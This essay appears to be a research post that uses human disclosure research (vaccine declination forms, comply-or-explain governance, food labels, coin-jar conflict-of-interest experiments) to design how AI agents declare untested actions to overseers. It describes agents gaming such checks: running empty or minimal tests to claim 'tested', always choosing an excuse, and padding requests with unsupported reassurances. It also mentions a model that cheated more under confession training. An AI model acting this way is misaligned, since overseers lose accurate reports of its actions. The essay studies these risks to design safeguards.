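People who must declare something have the same four responses, and which they choose depends largely on how burdensome each is. Some hospitals require staff who refuse a flu vaccine to sign a form. *Identifying reasons for non-acceptance of influenza vaccine in healthcare workers* describes how English health trusts in 2018/19 asked these staff to declare that they knew the health consequences and to pick a reason from a list. In 2008, Philip Polgreen and colleagues reported that vaccination had risen by an average of about 12 percentage points at 22 American hospitals that introduced such forms. But most of the hospitals introduced other measures at the same time, and the English paper describes the evidence that forms raise uptake as weak. Its stronger argument for the forms is that they show why people decline.

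In interviews for *Nurses’ attitudes towards enforced measures to increase influenza vaccination*, some nurses said they would sign the form and skip the vaccine, but more said they would get vaccinated. One thought colleagues might "realise: 'I don't have any reasons.'" Others expected people to choose the injection because it was quicker than filling in the form.

This doesn't carry over well to AI agents. A nurse can avoid the paperwork by having an injection that takes seconds, whereas an agent can write "not tested" in a moment and might need ten minutes to run the test. A harness that runs the test automatically would make testing the easier option, but requiring a long justification wouldn't, since the agent can write one almost instantly.

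British listed companies are under a rule even closer to compulsory statements. They must follow a code of good governance, which covers matters such as board independence, or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of these companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained very little information.

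In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the others, including some that followed it to the letter. An overseer who refuses every untested script makes the same mistake as an investor who treats every departure as a bad sign. Such refusals also give agents a reason to run an empty test just so they can write "tested". A fixed list of reasons prevents vague prose, but an agent could still choose "cannot_check" every time, so the harness should verify the reason as well.

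Food labels have had clearer effects on the companies that must declare. In 2019, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined studies of many kinds of food labelling and found that manufacturers had cut trans fats by about 64% and salt by about 9%. Manufacturers also faced bad publicity and local bans on trans fats, so labels may not explain the whole reduction. A 2016 Chilean law required black "high in" labels on packaged foods that exceeded limits for sugar, salt, saturated fat or energy. Marcela Reyes and colleagues found that the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the law's first phase.

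As with the Californian chemical warnings, makers could avoid the label by improving the product. Those who lied were likely to be caught, because a laboratory can measure the sugar in a biscuit. But Nano Barahona and colleagues found that many Chilean breakfast cereals ended up just below the limits. An agent could likewise barely meet its requirement by testing the merge script on a copy with only three customers. The guarantee should therefore state what the test covered, not just that one took place.

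### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

A person can also tell the truth in the required statement and become less honest elsewhere. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. In one group, the guessers learned that their adviser wanted a high guess.

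| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know about the adviser's interest. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4.00, which more than offset the extra scepticism, so the guesses went up.

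Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found support for both explanations in further experiments. Disclosure did harm when recipients didn't discount the advice enough.

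The effect doesn't always appear. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, describe laboratory results as conflicting. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm, but Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor's bias is much harder for a patient to spot. An overseer reading a plausible description of a database script is probably closer to the patient's position.

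In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers with a reputation to protect give information about jars of coins. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen bias even among such advisers, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An agent has no comparable reputation unless the harness records its false claims and overseers can see the record.

The effect of disclosure also depends on whether the adviser can avoid the conflict. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment couldn't. In later experiments, advisers could turn down the conflicted payment, and they did so more often when they would have had to disclose it. Similarly, an agent can usually avoid having to declare a missing test by running the test. A change that nobody can undo is harder to avoid, like the conflict in the coin-jar experiment, so having to declare it is more likely to lead the agent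 to exaggerate.

Strategic exaggeration could plausibly carry over to AI agents. If a "not tested" notice lowers approval and phrases such as "routine, low-risk change" raise it, training on approvals would favour adding such phrases whenever the notice appears, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. Moral licensing is more doubtful because it depends on feeling entitled to something. A model might imitate the pattern from human writing, but there is no direct evidence of this.

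Confession training has a similar structure, since the model keeps its reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it. OpenAI's model cheated more as its confessions improved, but the weak judge was rewarding the cheating anyway, so the increase isn't evidence that confessing encouraged it.

An experiment could settle much of this. Agents would write requests to run the same untested scripts, and half the requests would have to include a line about testing. Researchers would then count the unsupported reassurances in the rest of each request. They should repeat the count after training the agents on approvals, because agents might exaggerate only after exaggeration has won them approval. If they do exaggerate, the harness could write the description of the action as well as the guarantees, or show the agent's own description only when the overseer asks for it.
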